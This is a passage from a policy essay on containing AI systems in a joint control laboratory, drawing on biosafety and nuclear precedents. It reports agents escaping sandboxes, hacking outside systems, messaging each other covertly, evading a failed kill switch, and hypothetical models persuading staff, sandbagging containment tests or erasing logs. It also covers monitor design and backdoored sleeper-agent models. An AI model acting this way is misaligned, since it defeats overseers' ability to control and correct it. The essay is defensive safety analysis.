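A full clearance at an American nuclear laboratory normally requires citizenship. A joint laboratory cannot adopt this rule, and the industry it would recruit from is very international. Harris and Harris write that a large fraction of the researchers in leading American laboratories are Chinese nationals, and warn that Beijing puts pressure on people through relatives, money and other ties to China. The engineer accused in the OpenAI case is a Saudi citizen. In an earlier case, *Chinese National Residing In California Arrested For Theft*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office, announced charges against a Google engineer accused of stealing AI secrets while secretly working for two Chinese companies.

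Nationality is nevertheless a poor filter. Hall and Greenglass were born in New York, and Fuchs was a British citizen by the time he reached Los Alamos. All three acted mainly from political conviction. An AI researcher might likewise leak a model because they believe no government should be the only one to have it, and a check of bank accounts and foreign relatives would not reveal that belief.

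Rival countries would also find it very hard to vet each other's citizens properly. Investigators have to read police and bank records, and talk to neighbours and former employers. American officials cannot do this freely in China, nor Chinese officials in the United States, so each side would depend on documents from the government it suspects. Private companies have even fewer powers. Thiergart and colleagues propose a long disclosure form modelled on the American government's, with interviews for the most sensitive jobs, but doubt that this is enough without official help.

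The laboratory could rely less on vetting if staff always worked in pairs drawn from rival states. An American and a Chinese scientist, for example, would have to conspire before either could take the weights. Two colleagues from the same country are a weaker check because they may share a loyalty or an employer. Pairing would guard against one person removing disks or entering commands alone, but it would not stop either scientist from remembering an idea and telling someone at home. Member states would therefore have to assume that what their own people learn there will reach their governments.

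### What secrecy costs

Limiting what staff know about their work can make dangerous work more dangerous. In 1944 and 1945, workers at Oak Ridge handled enriched uranium without knowing what it was for. Emilio Segrè, a physicist visiting from Los Alamos, saw that they were storing it in ways that could start a chain reaction. Richard Feynman, another Los Alamos physicist, was sent to help. He insisted on explaining the physics to the workers because they could not follow the safety rules properly without it. The army agreed, and the plant changed its methods.

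AI control is likely to produce similar cases. A team that tests a model for deception needs to know how another team trained it, and the person who notices something odd may not have access to the information needed to understand it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect security to conflict with productivity more when protecting ideas than when protecting weights. At their two highest security levels, researchers would work in isolated rooms with limits on travel and communication. Many of the best scientists, who can earn a great deal elsewhere, would probably refuse to work under these conditions.

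Strict protection of the weights also hinders control research. Most users of a model need only its answers, but researchers who want to understand it look inside, change some of the numbers and see what happens, often dozens of times a day. The draft SL5 standard bans this kind of interactive programming in the weight enclave, where every piece of code must pass a test and be signed before it runs. If each approval takes a day, an afternoon's work takes several weeks. The laboratory would need approved tools flexible enough for most experiments, and smaller, less dangerous models outside the enclave that researchers could experiment on freely.

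A laboratory for AI control could protect some things more strictly than others. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues allow for a high security level for weights and a lower one for ideas, depending on how valuable each is to an attacker. The laboratory could keep its strongest models at SL5 and let most of its scientists discuss methods openly within the building, as Oppenheimer did. It would have to accept that some of those methods would reach rival governments. Leaking a technique that only makes AI systems safer would do little harm and might do some good. The laboratory could reserve strict compartments for the few techniques that also make AI systems more capable, provided that someone can identify them.

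## Keeping the AI systems under study contained

Fences, searches and clearances do little to stop an AI agent from escaping over a network cable. BSL-4 laboratories, which Cass-Beggs and colleagues chose as their model, are the better guide to preventing this. But biological containment has failed fairly often, mostly for ordinary reasons such as a leaking pipe or a hurried researcher, and AI poses additional problems that viruses don't.

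### How a BSL-4 laboratory works

The standard American handbook is *Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories (BMBL) 6th Edition*, from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). Its foreword describes it as advice, although some people treat it as a regulation. It starts from risk assessment because no single document could foresee every combination of pathogen and procedure. The World Health Organization's equivalent, the *Laboratory Biosafety Manual*, has a section on maximum containment.

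*Biorisk Management in High-Containment Laboratories* (Garbuglia, Zulian and colleagues, 2026) describes the four risk groups into which biologists sort pathogens. Group 1 does not cause disease in healthy adults. Group 2 causes disease that is rarely serious and often treatable. Group 3 can kill the infected person but is less of a threat to the wider community, and a treatment or vaccine may exist. Group 4 endangers both the infected person and the community, and there is usually no treatment or vaccine.

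Biosafety levels also run from 1 to 4, but they describe the laboratory. At level 1, staff work at an open bench. Level 2 adds ventilated cabinets for work that may cause splashes or spray. At level 3, staff enter through two sets of doors, and air flows inwards. Level 4 separates the worker from the pathogen completely.

The level depends on the work as well as the risk group. A hospital can test blood for HIV at level 2, but a laboratory that grows the virus in large, concentrated quantities needs level 3. A newly discovered virus that closely resembles a level 4 virus is handled at level 4 until scientists know enough to move it down.

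The main dangers to staff at biosafety level 4 are infectious particles in the air and droplets that land on the eyes, mouth or broken skin, according to Florida State University's *BSL 4*. *Summary of Changes to the World Health Organization Laboratory Biosafety Manual*, from the biosafety association ABSA, describes two laboratory designs that guard against these dangers. In a cabinet laboratory, the pathogen stays inside a row of sealed boxes, and staff handle it through thick gloves fixed to the front. In a suit laboratory, staff wear sealed suits supplied with air through a hose. The pressure in the suit is higher than in the room, so if the suit tears, air blows out through the hole and keeps the pathogen away from the skin.

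Fans keep the whole laboratory at a lower pressure than its surroundings. Exhaust air from a suit laboratory passes through two high-efficiency filters in a row. Each catches at least 99.97% of particles 0.3 micrometres across, about the hardest size to catch. If each filter lets through 3 in 10,000 of the particles that reach it, about 9 in 100 million get outside. If the exhaust fan fails, an interlock stops the supply fan, which would otherwise push contaminated air out through any cracks.

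Solid waste leaves through a steam steriliser built into the wall, with a door on each side. The outer door stays locked until the cycle finishes. Liquid waste runs into tanks, where heat or chemicals kill any organisms in it. People leaving stand in a chemical shower that disinfects their suits, then undress and wash. Only one door of each airlock can open at a time.

Laboratories test these systems every year and after any major change, according to Michigan State University's summary of the American handbook. *Framework for Leadership and Training of Biosafety Level 4 Laboratory Workers* recommends that staff learn the theory, then get hands-on practice, then work beside an experienced colleague. For decades training was informal, because few people did such work and laboratory directors trained their own staff. ISO 35001 is an international standard for managing biological risks, but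 Garbuglia and colleagues report that few laboratories use it and that many countries do not require it for a licence.

### How pathogens have escaped

In December 2003, a researcher at a BSL-4 laboratory in Taipei caught SARS, the deadly respiratory disease that had spread around the world earlier that year. The laboratory kept the virus in a sealed cabinet, which contained it until the researcher opened an attached chamber by hand. Shortly before leaving for a conference in Singapore, the researcher had found spilled waste in the chamber and, to save time, sprayed it with alcohol and reached in to clean it up without full protection. The researcher developed a fever only around the end of the trip and stayed at home for several days before going to hospital. Nobody else caught the disease.

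In 2007, foot-and-mouth disease, a livestock disease, escaped from a site at Pirbright in southern England and reached eight farms. The strain dated from 1967 and no longer circulated anywhere, but vaccine makers still used it. A government-funded research institute and the vaccine company Merial shared the site. Waste from Merial's production leaked into the soil from old pipes on its way to the institute's final treatment plant. The institute owned the pipes, Merial sent much of the virus through them, and the two had not settled who should pay to replace them.

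A joint AI laboratory could easily have the same problem. If one member state supplies the building, another the network equipment and a company the models, each may assume that someone else is checking the connection between them. One named organisation should be responsible for every route out of the laboratory, including those it does not own.

Garbuglia and colleagues report a study that counted 309 incidents, eight of them fatal, in laboratories of all kinds between 2000 and 2021. The incidents involved 51 pathogens, and procedural errors by staff accounted for 69.3% of them. In experiments with a fluorescent tracer, people made between 1 and 26 errors per 1,000 pipetting steps. Equipment and supplies also fail. In 2014 a vaccine plant in Belgium released poliovirus into the wastewater. In the Chinese city of Lanzhou in 2019, expired disinfectant let *Brucella* bacteria escape into the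 air, and the city had counted 10,528 cases by the end of November 2020.

Some failures went unnoticed for a long time. In 2014 a CDC laboratory accidentally contaminated a mild bird flu virus with a deadly one and sent it to another laboratory, which discovered the mistake. The same year, vials dating from 1946 to 1964, some containing smallpox, turned up in an unsecured storeroom near Washington.

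### How often, and from how many laboratories

Nobody knows how many BSL-4 laboratories exist. King's College London's *Boom in labs handling dangerous pathogens* (2023) counted 69 operating, under construction or planned, up from 59 two years earlier. Dark Daily's *Of 27 BSL-4 labs assessed, Global Biolabs ranked only seven* reports that 51 of the 69 were in operation. Garbuglia and colleagues cite two other counts, 43 from the World Health Organization and 110 from a recent study. About 50 to 60 in operation is probably a fair guess. According to King's College London's *Global BioLabs Report 2023*, about three quarters of those operating in 2023 were in cities, where a leak would quickly expose many people.

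Accident rates are even less certain, because many countries do not require laboratories to report accidents. The United States has better records than most. According to *Containing the accidental laboratory escape of potential pandemic influenza viruses*, American laboratories filed 639 reports between 2004 and 2010 of possible releases of the most tightly regulated pathogens and toxins. Eleven of these reports involved an infected worker, and none of those workers died or infected anyone else.

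The same paper reports 1,362 American BSL-3 laboratories in 2008. If that many had operated for all seven years, the rate would be about 0.12% per laboratory per year (11 infections in 9,534 laboratory-years). This figure is rough, since some of the 11 infections may have happened in other kinds of laboratory and other infections were probably never reported.

A risk that is low for any one laboratory in any one year becomes much higher over many laboratories and many years, as *Modeling the effects of routine screening for accidental lab-acquired infections* points out. Suppose each laboratory has a 0.2% chance of an escape each year. A single laboratory would then have one escape every 500 years on average. Ten laboratories over ten years add up to 100 laboratory-years, so the chance of at least one escape is 1 − 0.998¹⁰⁰, or about 18%. For 51 laboratories over ten years, it is about 64%.

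Most escapes end with one sick person or none. The greatest worry is potential pandemic pathogens, which Klotz and Sylvester (2014), in *The Consequences of a Lab Escape of a Potential Pandemic Pathogen*, define as pathogens that may be highly contagious and highly deadly and are not already circulating among people. The consultancy Gryphon Scientific estimated the chance of a pandemic from an accident in American research on these pathogens at between 0.002% and 0.1% per year. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* doubles this to include deliberate misuse and multiplies it by four to include other countries, which gives 0.016% to 0.8%. Over a century, that is a chance of between about 1.6% and 55%, so even after decades of experience with these laboratories, specialists cannot say whether such a pandemic is unlikely or more likely than not.

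Nobody knows how often AI systems would escape containment. The escape rate would also matter more for AI than for biology laboratories, because a single escape could be enough for a system to spread widely. An infected researcher usually infects nobody, and doctors can isolate the people who had contact with a patient, but an AI system that copied its weights to an outside server could make many more copies within hours.

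### The counterparts in an AI laboratory

Almost every layer of a BSL-4 laboratory has a plausible counterpart for software.

| BSL-4 laboratory | AI laboratory |
|---|---|
| Separate building or sealed zone | Air gap between the laboratory's computers and every outside network |
| Sealed cabinet or suit | Isolated test environment for each experiment |
| Air flows only inwards | Links that carry data only inwards |
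| Filtered exhaust, sterilised waste | Narrow output channel that staff monitor |
| Alarms and linked fans | Constant monitoring, a halt order, and an automatic stop if the controls fail |
| Four biosafety levels | Rules that become stricter with the model's abilities and the task |
| Yearly tests | Constant, deliberate attempts to break out |

A sandbox is an isolated test environment in which an AI system can run programs without reaching the rest of the computer. It is comparable to the sealed cabinet in a high-containment biology laboratory, with the air gap as the building around it. A laboratory needs sandboxes as well as an air gap because, even if nothing leaves the site, agents in one experiment might interfere with another experiment or with the laboratory's own controls.

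Researchers have to bring in data and software, and a cable that carries data in can usually carry it out. Engineers can prevent data from leaving this way by using a fibre-optic link that has a light source at the outer end and only a receiver at the inner end. No command can make the receiver transmit. The link is the nearest equivalent to negative air pressure, since it relies on physics and keeps working if somebody takes over the software.

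The outgoing channel is harder to design. The limit of 1 megabit per second from the last section protects the weights, but a short message can also do harm, for example by carrying instructions for an attack. Some experiments need only a far narrower channel. If the laboratory runs 1,000 tests a day and releases only a pass or fail for each, 1,000 bits leave per day. At that rate, sending out the weights of a 2-terabyte model would take about 44 million years. But researchers who want to know why a model failed have to read what it wrote, which requires a wider channel.

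OpenAI already grades its models by how much harm their abilities could do, and on 1 September it placed a model, Astra, in its highest category for cyberattacks for the first time. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the model can find unknown security flaws and exploit them in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI's rules also depend on the activity, much as laboratory rules differ between testing blood for HIV and growing the virus. In August the company required monitoring of training and tests in which its stronger models use tools, and for Astra it extended this to any use of the model with tools.

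But OpenAI did not conclude that Astra might belong in the highest category until 7 August, when the model already existed. A joint laboratory should instead follow the biologists' rule for new viruses, treating each new model as dangerous from the start of training and relaxing restrictions only when it has evidence that this is safe.

### The escapes of 2026

In July 2026, some of OpenAI's agents escaped from an isolated environment during an internal test of their hacking skills. They broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and into those of Hugging Face, a company whose website hosts AI models for other developers. The agents were also supposed to be isolated from each other, but they found a way to exchange messages. Landymore puts the number of agents at about 1,000 and reports that Anthropic, Meta and Google have since disclosed similar cases.

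Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI had not planned to release, according to the company's account in a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026). On 4 July an internal service that the agents were using became unstable and stopped. OpenAI began treating the matter as a security incident the next day and later described the episode as a "warning shot".

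OpenAI suspended many of its experiments and rebuilt the systems they ran on. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, describes the new rules. Programs written by a model must run in stronger sandboxes, and breaking through one barrier must not be enough to reach the internet. The company also paused one kind of training on its newest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold. It admits to "great cost and delays".

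The monitoring starts with small detectors that check the model's internal activity at every token. They pass anything suspicious to more thorough automated investigators, which look at the agent's actions and any reasoning it has written down. The goal is to alert staff within 30 minutes. If the staff cannot show within another 30 minutes that it was a false alarm, they have to pause the run. The monitoring takes about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors, so a laboratory would need roughly one extra chip for every five it monitors.

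Research at Anthropic and elsewhere has found that a model's written reasoning is an unreliable guide to its motives, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, told Fortune that the company trains its models in a way meant to keep them from learning to hide their intentions in that reasoning.

A month after OpenAI announced the new rules, another research model got past the barriers. On 20 September, during a training exercise, it gained limited access to the internet and sent questions to an outside chatbot. Monitoring detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the job ran for about two and a half hours before it stopped. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reported that the kill switch had failed. OpenAI then paused training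 and testing of its most capable models until 1 October while it found the cause and added two independent barriers.

In October OpenAI announced that its frontier models would no longer have internet access during training (Campbell, 2026, *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*). *Managing frontier AI risk*, which OpenAI published on 18 November, gives the fullest statement of the company's rules. Each frontier experiment now runs inside three barriers: a sandbox, a virtual machine (software that imitates a separate computer) and a boundary that cuts the whole group of computers off from the internet. Teams of OpenAI's strongest models try to break through these barriers. If the monitoring finds that a model has reached the internet, the job stops automatically.

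The halt order has its own system, which OpenAI's *Control Room* describes as a central switch that stops a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. The switch acts on the machinery that runs the models, so it works even if a researcher's program has no stop function. If the switch breaks down, output stops, much as the supply fan in a BSL-4 laboratory stops when the exhaust fan fails.

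At 1 gigabit per second, cutting the time needed to stop a job from two and a half hours to 35 seconds reduces what a model could send out in that time from more than half of a 2-terabyte set of weights to about 0.2%. But the 35 seconds start only once someone has decided to stop the job. Where the stop is not automatic, the August rules allow 30 minutes for the alert and another 30 to investigate it. In that hour, a model could send out almost a quarter of the weights at 1 gigabit per second but only about 0.02% at 1 megabit per second, so a slow output line gives people more time to decide whether to stop the job.

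Two escapes from OpenAI in a year is 1,000 times the illustrative biological rate of 0.2%. However, OpenAI had not built its research systems as a maximum-containment laboratory, and in July it was running an experiment that invited hacking. The escapes therefore reflect ordinary company practice in mid-2026 more than what a purpose-built site could achieve. Still, the September escape happened after a month of deliberate strengthening, so a laboratory cannot assume its containment works just because the design looks sound on paper.

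### What a virus cannot do

An AI agent making random attempts to escape containment is likely to succeed eventually, even if each attempt will probably fail. If each attempt has a 1 in 10,000 chance of success, the chance that at least one of 10,000 attempts succeeds is about 63%. A large team of agents can make that many attempts in an afternoon. Unlike viruses, agents can also learn from their failed attempts, and if they share what they learn, the later attempts will be better than random.

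Two filters are much better than one because the chance of getting through both is the product of the chances of getting through each. An agent's ability to learn also weakens this advantage, because an agent that has escaped one sandbox may already know how to escape another from the same supplier. The barriers therefore have to differ in kind. For instance, a software sandbox, a one-way fibre link and a guard at the door have few weaknesses in common. OpenAI's rule that no single break-in may open a path to the internet is a step in this direction, although all three of the company's barriers rely largely on software.

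A yearly test is reasonable for a biology laboratory's filters, because they wear out slowly and viruses do not get better at passing them. But a laboratory that trains increasingly capable models would have to retest its containment for each one, both during and after training. OpenAI's continual break-in attempts are the right idea, but they rely on existing models to predict what the next one will be able to do. A model trying to escape might also deliberately underperform when asked to look for weaknesses in its own containment. People and older, better understood models should therefore do part of the testing.

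A virus can escape through a researcher's carelessness, as in Taipei, but an AI system could also write to the people who study it and persuade them to let it out. It might promise a medical discovery in exchange for a connection, or convince a sympathetic scientist that it is suffering. In 2002 Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI tested this by playing a confined AI in typed conversations with two people who were sure they would never let one out. Both agreed to release it. Yudkowsky never published the conversations, so they are weak evidence, but a laboratory should at least prevent anyone who talks to a model from changing its barriers alone.

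A BSL-4 laboratory kills any pathogens in the material it sends out. Researchers cannot treat a model's answers this way, because the answers are what they need to study. A program can remove hidden data from an answer by rewriting it in plain words, and people can limit its length and refuse to run any code it contains, but these measures do not remove a persuasive argument. Researchers can avoid this problem by letting only other software read the answers and looking only at the scores, but they learn less that way.

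Escaped software is also hard to trace. At Pirbright, investigators matched the virus from the infected cattle to the strain in the laboratories next door, so they knew where to look for the leak. An infected person falls ill or develops antibodies, but a copy of a model on a rented server abroad has no noticeable effects unless somebody uses it. An agent that breaks into a computer may also be able to erase the record of the break-in. The laboratory should keep its logs on separate machines that no model under study can reach, and that accept new entries but never delete old ones.

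Software also has advantages over viruses. An AI laboratory can stop every model it is running within 35 seconds, which a biologist cannot do with viruses. It can record everything a model writes and does, then restart the same experiment from the same point with one thing changed. Staff don't fall ill from working near the models. They can also build a decoy copy of the laboratory's network, with nothing of value on it, and watch what a model does when it escapes into the decoy. Biologists have no comparable tools, and a laboratory that made full use of these might eventually contain AI systems more reliably than biology laboratories contain viruses. Speed is the main obstacle, because 10,000 agents that each write 50 tokens per second produce 17.5 million tokens in the 35 seconds before a halt takes effect.

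### Testing a system that never leaves

If a model has only worked in isolation, nobody knows how it behaves with real customers and websites. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) supports this objection with a case from earlier that year. OpenAI let a limited number of staff use a model built for long tasks, then withdrew access when the model failed in ways that the tests before release had not revealed. It built new tests from those failures and added monitoring of whole sessions before letting some of the staff use the model again. OpenAI concluded that releasing a model in small steps is valuable because developers learn from each step.

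OpenAI now has a stage between isolated research and public release in which its staff use the model. To reach this stage, a model must pass tests that include replays of recorded coding work. It can then access the internet and the company's internal messages and source code. 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI regards this as a major change in risk, and that every use is still monitored.

In this case, staff could withdraw the model because its mistakes were small enough to recover from. If the first serious mistake in real use is an escape that nobody can reverse, staff will learn of the problem too late to correct it. The objection is therefore strongest for models of moderate ability, where real use can teach a lot at acceptable risk, and weakest for the models that a joint laboratory would mainly exist to study.

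Isolated tests can also be more realistic than the objection assumes. A laboratory can copy a large part of the web, set up an imitation company with email, invoices and impatient managers, and let agents work there for weeks. The July escape began in an isolated test, so such tests can bring out dangerous behaviour, but the isolation has to hold. A replica still cannot reproduce how millions of strangers would use the system, and a capable model may detect that the company is fake and behave better than it otherwise would. Researchers could estimate this effect by giving older models, which are already in public use, the same tasks in the replica and comparing their behaviour in the two settings.

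Biologists mostly avoid the problem because nobody wants a live Ebola virus to leave the laboratory. They release vaccines, diagnostic tests and published papers instead, and doctors can test a vaccine without releasing the virus. A joint laboratory that studies control methods can similarly keep its strongest models inside permanently and send out the methods, which companies then test on weaker models that people already use. MAGIC and the other designs that promise useful AI systems must eventually release those systems. The 400 scientists advise keeping such systems under an air gap until they are proven safe, but their advice does not specify what evidence from inside the gap would count as proof.

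## Deciding which experiments may be run

Even good containment sometimes fails, so the surest way to prevent an escape is to avoid running the most dangerous experiments. Biologists have argued for fifty years about which experiments those are and who should decide. Their rules cover dual-use research, whose results can readily be used to do good or serious harm. For example, knowing which mutations let a flu virus spread between people helps health agencies recognise a dangerous strain early, but it also helps anyone who wants to make one.

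### Asilomar and the bird flu experiments

In the early 1970s biologists learned to insert DNA from one organism into another. Some feared that bacteria carrying genes from tumour viruses might infect people, and in 1974 a group led by the biochemist Paul Berg asked scientists everywhere to postpone the riskiest experiments. About 140 people met in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, to agree on how to resume. They decided to match the containment to the estimated risk of each experiment, and to use weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory. They also agreed to keep postponing a few experiments, such as copying genes from highly dangerous pathogens.

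*Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) describes how leading geneticists wrote guidelines with an expert panel at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research. NIH relaxed the guidelines within a few years because the feared accidents did not happen. In August 2026, NIH's *Request for Comment* proposed replacing them with a policy for all biohazards.

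The 1975 Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA, which scientists often cite as proof that a profession can restrain itself, is a limited precedent for AI. A pause was much easier then than it would be in AI, because few laboratories knew the technique and hardly any company earned money from it. The participants also left deliberate misuse off the agenda.

Misuse became the main worry in 2011. The H5N1 bird flu virus had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely spread between people. Two NIH-funded teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, wanted to know whether that could change. They used ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. Fouchier's team introduced three chosen mutations and then passed the virus from ferret to ferret ten times, until it spread through the air. Kawaoka's team put a mutated H5N1 surface protein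 on the 2009 pandemic flu virus, and the resulting virus also spread through the air between ferrets.

No general American rule required anyone to weigh the danger of misuse before such work began, so the argument started when the papers were ready to print. In December 2011 a US government advisory board asked the journals *Science* and *Nature* to publish the conclusions without the methods or the exact mutations. Opponents replied that health agencies needed to know the mutations to look for them in wild birds. Nobody found a workable way to give the details only to those who needed them. Participants in a World Health Organization meeting favoured full publication, and in March 2012 the board reversed its advice after reading revised manuscripts. It voted unanimously for publishing Kawaoka's paper and 12 to 6 for publishing Fouchier's. The Dutch government treated Fouchier's paper as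 an export that needed a licence, which it then granted. Both papers had appeared in full by June.

Flu researchers had meanwhile stopped this kind of work voluntarily. Yandell reported at the time, in *Regulating Dangerous Research*, that they resumed after a year, shortly before the government published new rules. The case showed that refusing publication can achieve little, because the viruses already existed and Fouchier had described the work at a conference in Malta months before the board gave its advice.

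### American rules from 2012 to 2025

The first American policy, from 2012, applied to 15 pathogens and toxins and seven kinds of experiment. In October 2014, after a series of accidents in government laboratories, the White House stopped new funding for experiments likely to make flu, SARS or MERS viruses deadlier or more contagious. The pause ended in December 2017, when the Department of Health and Human Services introduced a review framework. Agencies had to refer a proposal to the department if researchers could "reasonably" anticipate that it would create or use an enhanced pathogen with pandemic potential.

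In May 2024 the White House merged the rules into a single policy. Science's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024) reported that the policy would send more studies to special review, though fewer than a 2023 proposal would have. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, a long-standing critic of the government's rules, gave the policy an A minus but complained to Zimmer and Mueller (2024) that the public would learn too little about the research under review.

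The 2024 policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. On 5 May President Trump signed an executive order giving officials 120 days to replace it. In the meantime, the order suspended federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research, which gives an organism new or stronger properties. The replacement took more than 14 months. According to *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a report on the Chinese news site 虎嗅网, the government had paused 40 projects in 2025, about half concerning tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable.

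### The rules in late 2026

The United States Government (2026) issued the current policy on 20 July. It bans federal funding for research that seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving any of seven outcomes, if the result could seriously harm society:

- making a biological agent more harmful
- weakening immunity or a vaccine against it
- helping it resist treatment or evade detection
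- making it more stable or easier to spread
- letting it infect new species or tissues
- making people, animals or plants more susceptible to it
- bringing back an eradicated or extinct agent

Earlier rules relied mostly on lists of pathogens, whereas this one covers any agent. Research that only might lead to one of the outcomes can still receive funding after a review.

The lead scientist screens the proposal first and states in writing whether the rules apply. If the rules may apply, the scientist and a committee of at least five qualified members at the university or company write an initial analysis of risks and benefits. If a funding agency wants to support the project, the scientist and committee add a full assessment and a plan for reducing the risks. A single independent national body then has about 90 days to make a recommendation. The agency makes the final decision and can refuse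 funding.

Scientists whose work unexpectedly turns into prohibited research must stop immediately and report it within 24 hours. Violators can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years. The national body may audit up to 25% of the statements in which scientists say the rules do not apply. At that rate, a scientist who files four false statements has a 68% chance of having at least one audited (1 − 0.75⁴).

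Under the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Guidance for Assessing Biosecurity and Biosafety Risks*, funders first do a quick screen for known pandemic pathogens, changes that could enable large-scale harm, and agents of unknown risk. If the screen finds any of these, reviewers estimate how much harm an accident or misuse could do, and how likely that harm is given the procedures, the building and the staff's record. They then ask whether a safer experiment would give similar information. For example, to learn which genes make a virus contagious, a scientist can sometimes remove genes and see whether it spreads less. The guidance would allow research with potential for widespread harm only if its benefits are substantial and near-term, no safer alternative exists, and the researchers can show that they work safely and have minimised the remaining risk.

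The largest gap is research done without public funding. An organisation that receives federal life-science money has to check all its research and report risky private projects once a year. The government only "strongly" encourages organisations without such money to do the same, although not doing so may count against them if they later apply for funding. Banning the research everywhere in the United States would take an act of Congress. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* finds the same gap in the rules for screening synthetic DNA orders.

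The new system is not yet working. Under NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), a notice to grant holders, flagged projects stay paused until NIH issues its own instructions. The policy gives two deadlines for agencies to issue these instructions, one of 120 days, which passed on 17 November, and another of 180 days, which falls in mid-January 2027. Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a running list of rule changes for researchers, still listed no NIH instructions on 24 November.

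### How well the reviews have worked

The review group under the 2017 framework examined only four projects, according to *Research Reviewed Under the HHS P3CO Framework*, a page from the health department's preparedness office (ASPR). Two dated from 2013 and had been subject to the 2014 pause. The low number could mean that few scientists wanted to do such experiments, or that few told the reviewers about them.

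The evidence at least partly supports the second explanation. In January 2023 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, found that the words "reasonably anticipated" allowed "subjective and potentially inconsistent interpretations". As a result, the department could not be sure that it saw every proposal it should, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *HHS' oversight of pathogen research is lacking, report finds*.

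In a 2022 case, researchers at Boston University put the spike protein of the Omicron variant on the original COVID-19 virus, and the hybrid killed 80% of infected mice. Omicron alone killed none, but the original virus killed all of them, so people could argue about whether the experiment had made anything more dangerous. The team had not described the experiment to the NIH institute that supported its work, and the university said it had used its own money.

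Since 2025 the system has had the opposite fault of restricting too much research. The American Society for Microbiology (ASM, 2026) says the new policy bans such broad categories of research that it will weaken the country's response to outbreaks. Lipsitch thinks the policy could turn out anywhere "from too permissive to too restrictive" (quoted in SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*). Vague wording explains both faults, because scientists who want to do an experiment can read a rule narrowly and officials who fear blame can read it broadly.

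No one knows how many accidents the reviews have prevented. GAO reported in 2026 that the health department still does not always share key information about its risk reviews with the public, so outsiders cannot judge individual decisions either. Given this record, a joint AI laboratory should copy the sequence of steps used in biology, but with clearer triggers and more open decisions.

### Sorting dangerous data into tiers

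Bloomfield and colleagues want rules that leave less to judgement. The rules would cover data about viruses, because AI models trained on such data may help people design pathogens. When developers left viral proteins out of the training data for ESM3, a protein model, it did worse on tests about viruses. The developers of Evo 2, a DNA model, also left out sequences from viruses that infect people. The model learned little about those viruses, but it improved when researchers trained it further on the missing sequences.

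Bloomfield and colleagues propose five Biosecurity Data Levels:

| Level | What an AI system could learn from the data | Access |
|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | Almost all other biology | Open |
| BDL-1 | General patterns in viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex life | Managed, with logs |
| BDL-2 | How animal viruses jump between species or evade tests | Only for people with a confirmed identity |
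| BDL-3 | What makes human viruses contagious, deadly or resistant | Approval for each use, in a secure environment |
| BDL-4 | How to make potential pandemic viruses worse than natural ones | Screening in advance, in a secure environment |

In the secure environments, researchers bring their programs to the data and take out only results that somebody has checked. An independent board would write precise definitions, and researchers would get decisions by a guaranteed deadline and could appeal. The rules would bind everyone, whether or not they receive public money. The tiers are based on the assumption that a model needs data about a trait to learn it. Bloomfield and colleagues admit that some models already predict how fit a virus is from sequences alone, which would mean that the lower tiers need stricter protection.

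A joint laboratory could sort its own results in the same way. It would release most of them and keep a few in the building, using definitions written before anyone knows whose paper is affected.

### Why control research is dual-use

AI control research is dual-use as well. MAGIC's example was a method for getting the same ability from a smaller model. If a model with a tenth of the weights can match an existing one after training on the same text, training it takes only a tenth of the computation. A company that keeps its old budget of 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP could then build a model that would previously have taken 1.2 × 10²⁷ FLOP, if the method also works at the larger size.

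Safety research has already improved models' performance. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a technique for making models behave, people rate a model's answers, and training then favours the kind they prefer. Safety researchers developed much of the technique, and it also made chatbots useful enough to sell. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, cite it as a safety technique that improves performance. Tests can also lead to better performance. Evaluators who wanted to see a model's full ability told it to "think step by step", which raised its scores on many tasks, and developers have since built the instruction into some products.

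Other control experiments produce something dangerous on purpose. In January 2024 researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere described models they had trained to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, and code with hidden flaws when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove this behaviour, and one method taught the models to recognise the trigger more precisely. The finding is valuable because it gives developers a reason not to rely on such training, but saboteurs can also learn from the experiment how to build such a model.

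Publishing AI control research carries an additional risk that does not arise with research on viruses. Developers train new models on text from the internet, so a future model may learn a monitoring system's weaknesses from a paper that lists them.

### What should trigger a review

The triggers used in biology translate fairly well to AI. The first four rows below are adapted from outcomes in the 2026 American policy, and the last is adapted from NTI's category of agents with unknown risk.

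| Trigger in biology | Possible trigger in an AI laboratory |
|---|---|
| Making an agent more harmful | Training a model to deceive, to seek power or to carry out attacks |
| Evading detection or resisting treatment | Training a model to get past monitors or to resist correction |
| Spreading more easily | Giving a model the means to copy itself |
| Bringing back an extinct agent | Restoring an ability that developers had removed |
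| Working with an agent of unknown risk | First experiments on a model stronger than any before it |

Some results should also trigger a report. If a team accidentally finds a way to get more capability from the same amount of computation, it should stop work and report the finding before telling colleagues, as biologists must when an experiment becomes unexpectedly dangerous.

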